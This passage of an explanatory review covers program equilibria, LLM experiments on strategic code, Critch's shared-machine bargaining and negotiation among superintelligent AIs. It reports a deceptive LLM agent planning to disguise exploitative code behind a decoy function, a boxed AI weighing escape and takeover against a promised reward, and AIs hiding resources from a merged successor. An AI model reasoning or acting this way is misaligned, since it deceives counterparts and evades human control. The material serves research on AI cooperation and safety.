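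In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton of CLR extend Oesterheld's approach to players who have private information, and to more than two players. Their programs can make both an action and the disclosure of private information depend on what the other programs would do.

Oesterheld says on AXRP that he has very mixed feelings about theorems showing that many outcomes are possible in equilibrium, which game theorists often treat as good news. His reason is that these outcomes include some that are only slightly better for a player than the worst the other players could do to them. Mutual transparency makes those outcomes stable too, which matters to anyone worried about threats.

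### Do simulators and provers cooperate with each other?

εGroundedFairBot ignores extra spaces and different programming languages, because it responds only to what its opponent does. But a program could do this and still fail to cooperate with programs built on another principle. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, checks this for εGroundedFairBot, FairBot, PrudentBot and CIMCIC, the program that cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". All of them cooperate with one another under mild conditions. A copy-matching program cooperates with none of them.

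In the proof for FairBot, let F mean that FairBot cooperates with εGroundedFairBot, and let G mean that εGroundedFairBot is certain to cooperate in return.

1. □G → F, by the definition of FairBot.
2. F → G, because εGroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. □G → G, from lines 1 and 2.
4. G, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, so both do.

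PrudentBot needs to be modified because it checks that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and εGroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot 10% of the time when ε is 0.1. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot therefore requires only that the opponent defect with at least some probability θ, and the two programs cooperate if θ is no higher than 1 − ε. If θ is 95%, PrudentBot defects, and εGroundedFairBot cooperates with it only 10% of the time. In addition, ε must be low enough to make defection unprofitable. The limit is two thirds with the payoffs in Oesterheld's note and one half with those used here.

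The note ignores limits on proof length. These limits caused trouble for PrudentBot against DUPOC, but there is less reason to expect trouble here, because PrudentBot only has to follow a short piece of code to show how εGroundedFairBot treats DefectBot.

### Can language models read strategic code?

Most research on open-source games has been theoretical work on programs that people designed. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether large language models could read and write programs for these games.

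Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's SPARC benchmark uses 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from Axelrod, a public library. The strategies average 76 lines of code, and 154 are deterministic while 85 use randomness. A model reads a strategy and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Running the strategy gives the correct answer.

A model might recognize a famous strategy by its name, so they also made a version without comments or informative class names, and another with random strings in place of nearly all names. The table shows accuracy for selected models. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reason before answering by default, and the others were instructed to think step by step.

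| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Reasoning made a large difference. Without it, Mistral Small scored 40.2% on the original code and DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.7%. The models did worse on strategies that use randomness, which is unsurprising because chance can determine whether such a strategy defects within ten rounds.

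Scrambling the names lowered the best models' scores by only a few points, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones are better at programming. But the question has only two possible answers, so always giving the more common one would score at least 50%. The task is also much easier than FairBot's. The strategies respond to earlier moves and not to their opponent's code, so a model can answer by tracing ten rounds against a fixed opponent. It never has to predict a program whose behavior depends on what that program can infer about the model.

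### Agents that write programs for each other

In a further experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other. Each agent wrote a plan in English and turned it into Python. The programs then played ten rounds, with access to each other's current code. Afterwards, each agent saw the results and its opponent's program and could write a new program. Every pairing went through this ten times, in ten separate runs.

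All the agents were told to maximize their score. Some were also told to be as cooperative as possible and to avoid deceiving or harming the opponent, others to mislead the opponent wherever that helped, and the rest were told neither.

They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. A cooperative player therefore takes only coins of its own colour.

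All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents. The deceptive agents and plain maximizers exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. The plain maximizers did best in the Coin Game. GPT-4o classified the programs by how they responded to the opponent's previous program. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences, while deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency.

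In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's reply to each possible move and pick the best one. It also planned to hide this with a decoy function and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program has neither, and a reader can easily find the loop that tries each move against the predicted reply. The strategy was competent but largely undisguised. A better programmer might manage to hide it, which would make reading the code less reassuring.

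The agents' programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first of the ten matches, and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. This weakens the link with program equilibrium, because tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even when players can't read each other's code. The agents' cooperation therefore doesn't show that transparency was responsible, and a one-shot game would have been a better test of its effect.

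Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types would spread if those with above-average payoffs became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain maximizers took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable, and the starting mixture determined the result. The researchers call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. That term seems too strong, because the calculation compares only three sets of instructions, whereas a program equilibrium requires that no other program would do better.

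A smaller experiment is closer to the original theory. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, and each pair played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. A rule of cooperating only with exact copies would have failed because the programs differed. But the instructions also suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on tit-for-tat, so it's hard to know how much the similarity check contributed. The experiment also didn't include any program that looked similar but then defected.

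Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini write a program in response to its partner's code, then revise that program using scores and error messages. The model found the best joint outcome almost immediately in three simple coordination games, but results were unstable in a task where two agents gather food on a grid. The experiments show that a model can use a partner's code to coordinate. The players want the same thing in all of these tasks, so the experiments don't test whether a model would cooperate when it could gain by defecting.

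### What an opponent can actually see

In these experiments, an opponent can read the program but not the model that wrote it, so it can learn how the program will play this match but not what the model will write for the next one. If a neural network makes the decisions directly, there is no short program to read. Lin and colleagues give three reasons why another network can't simply take its weights as input: there may be billions of them, a network large enough to read them would be even harder for the first network to read, and very different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

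Simulation looks more promising here, because running a network doesn't require understanding it. Cooper and colleagues count this as an advantage over proofs. But the simulator needs a working copy of the whole system, and the simulated system must be unable to distinguish the simulation from the real game. A network that could distinguish them would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, for a payoff of 3. On AXRP, Oesterheld suggests studying cases where players see only part of each other, such as when they can see a language model's prompt but not its weights.

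It is also unclear whether anyone would choose to show their code. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the program it uses to decide on donations. But he points out that people can deploy an AI system without saying how it works, and that trading firms have good reason to keep their algorithms secret, since one trader's gain is usually another's loss. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner required disclosure in their game, and acknowledge that this may overstate what agents would know about each other in other settings.

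## One machine acting for several people who disagree

Two owners who don't trust each other's machines could share one. Andrew Critch turned to this idea after his theorem on cooperation by bounded proof, when he was a research fellow at MIRI and a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines two countries that might jointly deploy a very powerful AI system, and a couple who buy a household robot. Each country or spouse is a principal, a person or group the machine acts for. If the principals can't agree on how the machine should behave, each may get their own. For the countries, this could mean an arms race, with less time to make either system safe.

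When MIRI announced the paper, it added that whose values a superintelligence has matters far less than whether anyone has managed to align it at all. Developers who accept this have a strong reason to share. But they hold very different beliefs about how difficult alignment is, so a method for sharing has to work for people who disagree about facts as well as goals.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The standard result on combining people's goals, which John Harsanyi published in 1955, assumes that the people agree about the facts. Suppose the members of a group and whoever decides for them all maximize expected utility using the same probabilities, and the decision-maker respects unanimous preferences. Then the decision-maker's utility function must be a weighted average of the members' utility functions (Pivato and Tchouante 2024). Harsanyi took this as an argument for utilitarianism, but the economist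 Amartya Sen thought it had hardly any relevance to social ethics (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015).

A machine's designers can use the theorem without settling that dispute. Call a rule for what the machine does after every possible series of observations a policy. If Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes the expected value of

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂,

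where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are Alice's and Bob's utility functions and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are fixed, are not negative and add up to 1. (Strictly, a machine that gives Bob a weight of zero might pass up a chance to help him at no cost to Alice.)

We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The machine can choose between two policies at random, so it can reach every point on the line between them, and the region of possible results has no dents. At any point on the region's outer edge, a straight line can therefore touch the region without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

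In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets utility 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. The robot gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, splits it if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives Bob the whole cake if her weight is below one third. All three results are Pareto optimal, so the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and Alice and Bob have to bargain over them. The weights also depend on how each person's utility is scaled, since doubling all of Alice's utilities has the same effect as doubling her weight relative to Bob's.

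### Weights that change

Now suppose Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. Let each person's utility be their share of the cake, so neither cares about the weather itself. An equal split gives each of them 0.5. The robot could instead give Alice the whole cake if it rains and Bob the whole cake if it doesn't. By their own estimates, each then expects 0.9 of a cake, so both prefer this arrangement.

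*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer matters to nobody until two people bet on it, and then whoever holds the money needs to know it. The paper presents the same theorem as Critch's earlier paper.

The theorem gives the condition that a Pareto optimal policy must meet at every step. Let *h* be everything the machine has observed so far. It must choose the action *a* with the highest value of

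*w*₁ × P₁(*h*) × E₁(*a*, *h*) + *w*₂ × P₂(*h*) × E₂(*a*, *h*).

P₁(*h*) is the probability Alice would have assigned in advance to those observations, given the machine's actions. E₁(*a*, *h*) is the utility she should expect, given her own beliefs updated on *h*, if the machine now does *a* and follows its policy afterwards. P₂ and E₂ are defined the same way for Bob. The condition is recursive because the value of an action now depends on what the machine will do later, so one solves it backwards from the last step.

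Each new observation multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal had given it. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5, rain changes Alice's to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The robot now values a slice of cake for Alice nine times as much as a slice for Bob, so it gives her the whole cake. If it stays dry, the weights are reversed and Bob gets the whole cake.

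The machine also has to judge what is good for each person by that person's own beliefs. If Alice and Bob disagree about which of two routes is faster, it sends Alice's parcel by the route she thinks is faster, even if Bob's weather forecasts have been more accurate than hers.

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes. The result is Harsanyi's theorem.

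Critch proves the general case with an imaginary coin that lands heads with probability *w*₁. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and the machine receives her utility; otherwise, Bob's beliefs and utility apply. A policy's expected utility is then *w*₁ times what Alice expects from it plus *w*₂ times what Bob expects, so a policy that maximizes it is Pareto optimal. The machine can't see the coin, but it can infer the probability of heads from its observations. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to *w*₁ × P₁(*h*), which is Alice's weight in the recursion.

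This proof turns two people who disagree into one expected-utility maximizer with an odd goal. The machine acts as though it were unsure whose goals are correct and as though the weather were evidence about this. Critch finds this reading a bit unnatural, but suggests that people whose own outlook is a mixture of this kind might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question. The proof also means that the machine's problem has only one decision-maker. Alice and Bob bargain before the machine starts, and the theorem doesn't model how.

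### How large a disagreement has to be

If the weights were fixed and equal, and each person's utility equaled their share of the cake, the robot would be indifferent to who gets the cake and could settle the bet through its tie-breaking alone. Critch's numbers rule this out. Each person gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it, so the bet is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 to each, while an equal split is worth 20. Critch checks every fixed weighting, including those that produce ties, and under each one at least one of the two people expects 20 or less.

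If the disagreement is smaller, with Alice giving rain a 60% chance and Bob giving it 40%, their weights after rain in this version are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4. Alice's share of the total is below two thirds, so the robot still splits the cake. Both prefer this, because the bet would be worth only 18 to each. The recursion therefore settles only bets that both sides would have wanted to make.

Critch stresses that a machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob can still be Pareto optimal. The theorem does not guarantee that Bob does better than his disagreement point, which is what he gets if bargaining fails. A country that could win a race might therefore refuse a Pareto optimal deal.

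Critch lists further problems, including how principals could trade information for influence and how to get honest answers from them. He was right to treat honesty as unsolved, because a principal can gain by misreporting its beliefs. One referee, in a public review of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), thought the scheme eliminates cheating because a principal gains influence by predicting well. Suppose Alice and Bob both think the chance of rain is 10%, start with equal weights, and get utilities of 0, 20 and 30 from none, half and all of a cake. If both are honest, the robot always splits the cake and each gets 20. If Alice instead reports a 30% chance, rain raises her share of the total weight to 75% and she gets the whole cake. If it stays dry, her share falls only to about 44% and she still gets half. By her true beliefs, she now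 expects 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, and Bob expects 18.

### A robot on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small machine that acts for two principals and tested it in FrozenLake, a standard simulation in which an agent crosses a grid one square at a time. The grid had two goals. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move goes where the agent intends. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so a move fails 20% of the time.

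In one run the ice wasn't slippery. The agent first headed for goal 2, in the top right corner. By the ninth frame it had made eight moves without a slip, and it turned down towards goal 1. Principal 1 was certain of eight successes in a row, while Principal 2 would have given them a probability of 0.8^8, or about 17%, so Principal 2's weight relative to Principal 1's had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value.

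In the other run the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had given this a probability of zero, so Principal 1's weight became zero and the agent went to goal 2.

Desai and colleagues also examined how each run would look to the losing principal by simulating the rest of the journey 100 times from each position, using that principal's beliefs. Principal 2 kept expecting a good chance of success until the agent turned at frame 9, when the estimate fell sharply, while Principal 1 knew after one slip that the agent would never come.

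The experiment shows that software can carry out the recursion, but the theorem already guaranteed that the weights would move in this way. The referees wanted more varied tests, and one pointed out that the agent isn't really doing reinforcement learning, because it plans from models it has from the start. Another doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair deal to an efficient one that favours the other side. That referee also thought people might not be able to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

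### Losing nearly all influence

Principal 1's weight can never recover, since zero multiplied by anything is zero. A principal who claims to be certain therefore risks losing all weight permanently. If Principal 1 had given slippery ice a 1% chance, the probability of a slip on the first move would have been 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, compared with Principal 2's 0.2. Principal 1's weight relative to Principal 2's would have dropped to a hundredth of its starting value. After the slip, Principal 1 would have been sure that the ice was slippery, so the two would have made the same predictions from then on and the ratio of their weights would not have changed further.

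Principals who never change their minds can lose almost all their weight by bad luck. Suppose Alice always gives a 90% chance of rain and Bob always gives 10%. Each wet day multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 9, and each dry day divides it by 9. If the true chance is 50%, they are equally wrong, but over 100 days the numbers of wet and dry days will typically differ by about eight. With 54 wet days and 46 dry ones, the ratio would be multiplied by 9^8, or about 43 million. Real forecasters would learn from the weather, which would slow this down, but people can hold on to political or religious predictions for a very long time.

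A principal who has lost this much has a reason to back out. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract" once the bets are settled. Desai and colleagues have the same worry. If a couple shares a robot, the partner who loses the bets can unplug it. A country that has lost its influence over a shared military system might attack the system, and the other country should expect this when it signs the contract.

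One remedy is to guarantee each side a minimum. If the loser of the weather bet always keeps a quarter of the cake, each person expects 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, which is less than 0.9 but more than 0.5. The theorem implies that any such guarantee that changes what the machine does gives up something both sides wanted at the start. The guarantee may well be worthwhile if it stops the loser from wrecking the arrangement. The model can't be used to check this because it leaves out what principals do after the machine starts, which Critch and Russell describe as a separate problem for later work.

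### Agreement that rests on incompatible beliefs

Alice and Bob agree to the weather bet only because at least one of them is wrong. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin thought that such agreement should carry no weight. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), which he wrote in 1997, calls unanimity spurious if people prefer the same option for different reasons. He argues that a bare preference, even a rational one, gives an outside observer no reason to act. The observer has to look at people's reasons, and conflicting reasons don't combine into a reason for the group. A paper by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler has a starker example, in which two men agree to fight a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning.

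*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) makes the objection more precise. If Alice likes apples and Bob likes bananas, they should trade, and nobody can say that either is mistaken. If Ann and Bill bet on next year's oil price because she gives a high price a two-thirds chance and he gives it one third, they can't both be right. The paper counts a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and would also prefer it under some single belief that they all shared.

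This test allows some deals between people who disagree. In one of their examples, an inventor thinks her company has a 90% chance of making $10 million but won't risk $1 million of her own. An investor who gives it only a 30% chance puts up the money in exchange for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million. The deal passes because both would also want it if they shared her belief. The weather bet fails because Alice gains only if the chance of rain is above one half, and Bob only if it is below.

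One of several possible replies, which Gilboa and colleagues call coherent, is that probabilities are only part of how we describe someone's preferences, so a difference in belief is no more suspect than a difference in taste. They answer that people argue about probabilities and ask experts for them, which nobody does about whether to like bananas. This makes the reply hard to accept for factual questions such as the weather.

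A better reply is that Mongin's observer judges what is good for a group, while Critch asks what two parties would sign. Mongin separates what people prefer from what they decide, and he doesn't think spurious unanimity undermines the authority of a unanimous democratic decision. Two countries might likewise be entitled to make a bet that an observer would advise against. This reply works best when the people who sign would bear the losses themselves, and much less well when leaders bet with their citizens' future.

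Alice and Bob could also talk first. If their disagreement comes from having different information, sharing it would remove the bet. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior can't disagree about a probability once their estimates are common knowledge. Critch assumes that each principal knows the other's beliefs and still doesn't want to change their own, so his principals must have started from different priors.

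Another option is to average people's beliefs as well as their utilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the Pareto condition only where people agree on the probabilities, and find that the group's utilities and beliefs are then both weighted averages of its members'. With equal weights, such a robot would give rain a 50% chance and, with Critch's utilities of 20 and 30, split the cake, even though Alice and Bob would both have preferred the bet.

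Economists haven't settled the matter. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson suggest that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people who can't assign a single probability to each event. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) still attributes impossibility results in this field to spurious unanimity.

Betting helps least with the most important disagreement in an AI race, where one developer thinks a system is safe and another thinks it will kill everyone. The recursion would give the pessimist more influence after a catastrophe, when they could no longer use it. The developers could bet only on earlier signs, such as the results of safety tests.

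### One or many people, one or many machines

By 2020 Critch had a wider scheme in which a machine shared by several people is one of four cases. He presented it in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), written with David Krueger, then at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The paper describes people as delegating tasks to AI systems, and sorts the problems by whether there is one human or several, and one AI system or several, listing the humans first. An institution counts as a single human if it is united enough for a machine to treat it as one.

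| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human or institution** | Single/single: a person with an assistant | Single/multi: a firm with a fleet of robots |
| **Many humans or institutions** | Multi/single: a couple sharing a robot | Multi/multi: rival firms' trading programs |

For each case, "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (ARCHES) considers whether people can understand the systems, instruct them, and keep or regain control when the first two fail. It says that technical research on catastrophic AI risk had focused mainly on single/single delegation, in which one person delegates to one AI system. This supports the critics' charge. Of the paper's 29 research directions, 12 are under single/single and four are under multi/multi, which covers several people and several systems. The paper places open-source games under single/single control, so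 it doesn't classify all work on several agents as work on a world with many owners.

Critch and Krueger argue that single/single delegation won't last. Outsiders will want a share of any powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also earn money by selling copies, and rivals will try to build their own. Their argument is plausible unless the first system improves itself as fast as Yudkowsky expected.

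It is less clear that researchers need to prepare. On the optimistic view, people who can control their own AI systems will manage the rest through ordinary politics. In 1987, for example, countries agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. On the pessimistic view, technology can change faster than people can coordinate, as when competing trading algorithms contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, or when generals in the First World War faced machine guns with outdated tactics. Critch and Krueger don't predict which view is right, but they argue that it is wise to work on multi/multi problems before society becomes unstable enough to need the answers. That is a good reason to do some of this work, but it leaves open how much effort to move from single/single problems, which are also unsolved.

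In one of their scenarios, no single group is at fault. Group A deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies it. Group A's system finds the algorithm and becomes too powerful to stop. Each group may have had good reasons of its own to continue, but nobody was responsible for making the combination safe.

### Work since 2020

Critch kept working on cooperation and on risks involving many parties. He published an essay on multipolar failure in 2021 and the paper on DUPOC and CUPOD in 2022. In 2023 he and Russell published a taxonomy of society-wide AI risks that classifies them by whose actions cause the risk, whether those actors are united and whether they act deliberately.

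These works, like Jessica Taylor's 2025 paper with Wyeth and colleagues, mostly concern agents or institutions that stay separate. They don't develop the recursion for a shared machine.

Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, came closer to Harsanyi's question in a 2022 series of posts on "geometric rationality". He explored multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them. A product is zero if anyone gets nothing, so this protects people whom a weighted sum might ignore. But it doesn't protect the loser of a bet if each person's expected utility is based on their own beliefs. The weather bet then scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while the equal split scores only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

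## Bargaining between superintelligent utility maximizers

Critch's theorem does not set Alice's and Bob's weights, so they have to bargain over them before the shared machine starts. Writers around MIRI had been asking since 2008 how maximizers with nothing in common would bargain.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, complained that the usual story about two arrested criminals is misleading because hardly anyone can really imagine caring nothing about the other prisoner. He replaced one prisoner with a paperclip maximizer, an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that the AI can use to make paperclips. Each side has one chance to defect by seizing some of the substance, which destroys part of the supply. If both cooperate, two billion people live and the AI gets two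 paperclips. If both defect, one billion live and the AI gets one paperclip. If only one side defects, it gets three billion lives or three paperclips, and the other side gets nothing. These are the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

Most people feel that humans should defect here, since a billion lives matter more than two paperclips. But the AI cares as little about lives as people care about paperclips, and if both sides defect for this reason, a billion people die who could have lived. Yudkowsky doesn't say in the post what to do, and when a reader took it as an argument for defecting, he replied, "I didn't say I would defect." The question matters even to someone with no sympathy for the AI, because they might still want a deal with it.

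### When an AI would rather deal than fight

The argument that a maximizer will resist its makers is strongest if the maximizer is sure to win. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AIs that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. Such an AI has to compare making a deal with humanity to the gamble of trying to defeat it, and the deal looks better as the AI's chance of winning falls.

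*Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon's talk on joint work with Shulman, gives the example of an AI in a box that can either try to escape or cooperate for a guaranteed reward. If it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance that people will catch it and shut it down. If taking over is worth 1 to the AI and being shut down is worth 0, it cooperates if the reward is worth more than 0.8.

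The answer therefore depends on how much the AI gains from extra resources. If its utility is proportional to the resources it controls, people would have to offer it more than 80% of the universe. If it only wants copies of a certain genome, up to some modest number, and a trillionth of the universe is enough to make them all, then that trillionth gives it the maximum utility of 1, and it stays in its box. Shulman suggested building AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, in case nobody finds a way to make AI robustly safe.

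The AI also has to believe the promise. If it thinks there is only a 75% chance that people will keep the promise, even a reward that would satisfy it completely has an expected value of only 0.75, and it tries to escape. People might break their word once the AI is no longer a threat, or their society might become too unstable to keep it. Salamon thinks small promises that people can keep quickly are more credible. She also points out that the method works only in a middle range of power, because a weak AI is no threat and a very strong one is more likely to win than people are to keep their promise. She recommends the idea as an extra precaution but warns against relying on it.

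An AI might also restrain itself because people are useful to it. Thompson (2025) applies the economics of predatory rulers to a superintelligence that wants to acquire as much as it can. A ruler who takes everything leaves people no reason to produce anything. For example, if people would produce 100 units without tax and one unit less for each percentage point of tax, a ruler collects the most with a 50% tax, which yields 25 of the 50 units produced. In Thompson's model, a superintelligence with no rivals restrains itself for this reason, and competing superintelligences restrain themselves further if people can flee from one to another. This challenges the assumption that a misaligned superintelligence must destroy humanity, but only while people produce something that the AI couldn't get with fewer resources by replacing them.

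### Merging into a joint successor

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, that two AIs that want to avoid a fight could merge into one. Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) compares the AIs to two companies. Companies that trade have to haggle, enforce contracts and put up with each other's secrets. Merging avoids much of this, but the merged company has to keep its managers and staff working in the owners' interests for as long as it exists.

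Two AIs might avoid that last cost by building a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions (the form Harsanyi's theorem requires if they share beliefs) and giving it everything they own. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

Each AI also needs to know that the other has handed everything over. If one keeps a secret data centre, it has a private force as well as its share of the successor's efforts, and the other can't discover this by reading the successor's code. AIs that can modify themselves could skip the successor and each adopt the compromise function, but then each must verify that the other has changed. Dai suggests that a trusted third party could check, which works until only two groups are left.

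Otherwise, Dai thought, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent in control of everything. This singleton would result from bargaining among many AIs, though critics accuse the early writers of assuming a lone superintelligence.

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, September 2008) argues that two expected-utility maximizers may refuse to merge into a third but agree to merge into a different kind of agent. This could happen if both want a prize that they can't divide, and both might accept a fair coin toss for it. But a successor that maximizes a weighted average of their utilities gives the prize to whichever side has more at stake after weighting. It tosses a coin only if there is an exact tie and its tie-breaking rule happens to be a coin toss. A successor that always insisted on the toss would prefer a lottery to either of its outcomes,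 which violates the independence axiom.

The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots used the same laws among themselves as with people. Dai later replied in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace with each other. He also worried that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a large advantage, developers who keep their AIs correctable would be at a disadvantage.

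Both conclusions depend on merging being practical, which is less obvious for neural networks than for the AIs Dai had in mind. Developers don't write utility functions into these networks, and researchers can't yet reliably read a network's goals from its weights. Two networks could still train a successor on some compromise, but checking the successor's goals would be much harder than reading an explicit utility function.

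### Two ways to divide the gains

Whether AIs merge or trade, they have to agree on terms. Suppose A and B both want the same 100 units of some resource, and each values every unit equally. If they go to war, A has a 60% chance of winning and B has 40%. The war destroys 30 units, and the winner takes the remaining 70. A therefore expects 0.6 × 70 = 42 units from war and B expects 0.4 × 70 = 28. These expected payoffs are the disagreement point. Both prefer a peaceful split of the 100 units if A gets more than 42 and less than 72.

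In 1950 John Nash proposed four conditions for choosing among such deals:

- the outcome is Pareto optimal;
- players in identical positions get the same;
- changing the scale on which someone's utility is measured makes no difference;
- removing deals that the players wouldn't have chosen makes no difference.

He proved that only one rule satisfies all four. It picks the deal with the highest product of the players' gains over the disagreement point,

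(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u* is what a player gets from the deal and *d* is what that player would get without one. If A gets *x* units, the product is (*x* − 42) × (72 − *x*). This is highest when *x* is 57, so A gets 57 units and B gets 43. Each gains 15, for a product of 225. A split of 60 and 40 would give only 18 × 12 = 216.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the last of Nash's conditions in 1975. In their solution, each player's gain is proportional to the most that player could gain from any deal the other would accept. Here A could gain at most 72 − 42 = 30 and B at most 58 − 28 = 30, so the result is again 57 and 43.

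The two solutions differ if some deals are impossible. Suppose B can't hold more than 48 units in peacetime, because the rest are deep inside A's territory. B can now gain at most 20, while A can still gain 30. The Nash solution still gives A 57 units and B 43, because ruling out other deals doesn't change it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the total gain of 30 in the ratio 3 to 2, so A gets 60 units and B gets 40. Two rational AIs could therefore insist on different solutions, each supported by a theorem.

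### What a liar can get

Both solutions take the players' utilities as given, so a player may gain by misreporting its own. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that a player who knows the other's preferences can force either solution to choose any deal that both sides truly prefer to disagreement. The player does this by claiming that every other deal is worse for it than no deal.

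For example, B could claim to need 57 units, to have no use for more, and to regard peace on any lesser terms as far worse than war. The Nash solution then gives B 57 units and A 43, just one more than A would expect from fighting. The lie has to be extreme because, if B claimed only a mild dislike of lesser terms, the Nash solution might be a lottery in which B sometimes gets 57 units and sometimes nothing.

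To manipulate the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the liar must also make the chosen deal look equitable. Armstrong finds this failure more disappointing because the solution forgoes maximizing anything in order to be fair, yet the liar still chooses the outcome. If both players lie this way, they usually reach no deal, which in the example means a war that neither wanted.

Armstrong's *Lying in negotiations* generalized the result. Under any bargaining rule, a liar who knows the honest player's utility function can choose any outcome the rule could have produced between that player and some other partner. A rule can avoid rewarding lies by limiting those outcomes. One such rule picks a player at random to decide everything, so neither has a reason to lie. With the 100 units, each AI would expect 50 on average. But if each would much rather have a certain 50 than an even chance of all 100, the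 rule wastes most of what they could gain from a deal.

His other suggestions are to find out what the other side really wants, to hide one's own preferences, and to deal with many partners so that no single lie works on all of them. AIs that can inspect each other's code might be better than people at finding out what the other side wants, but an AI that can read its partner's preferences while hiding its own is also best placed to lie.

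### Agents with different ideas of fairness

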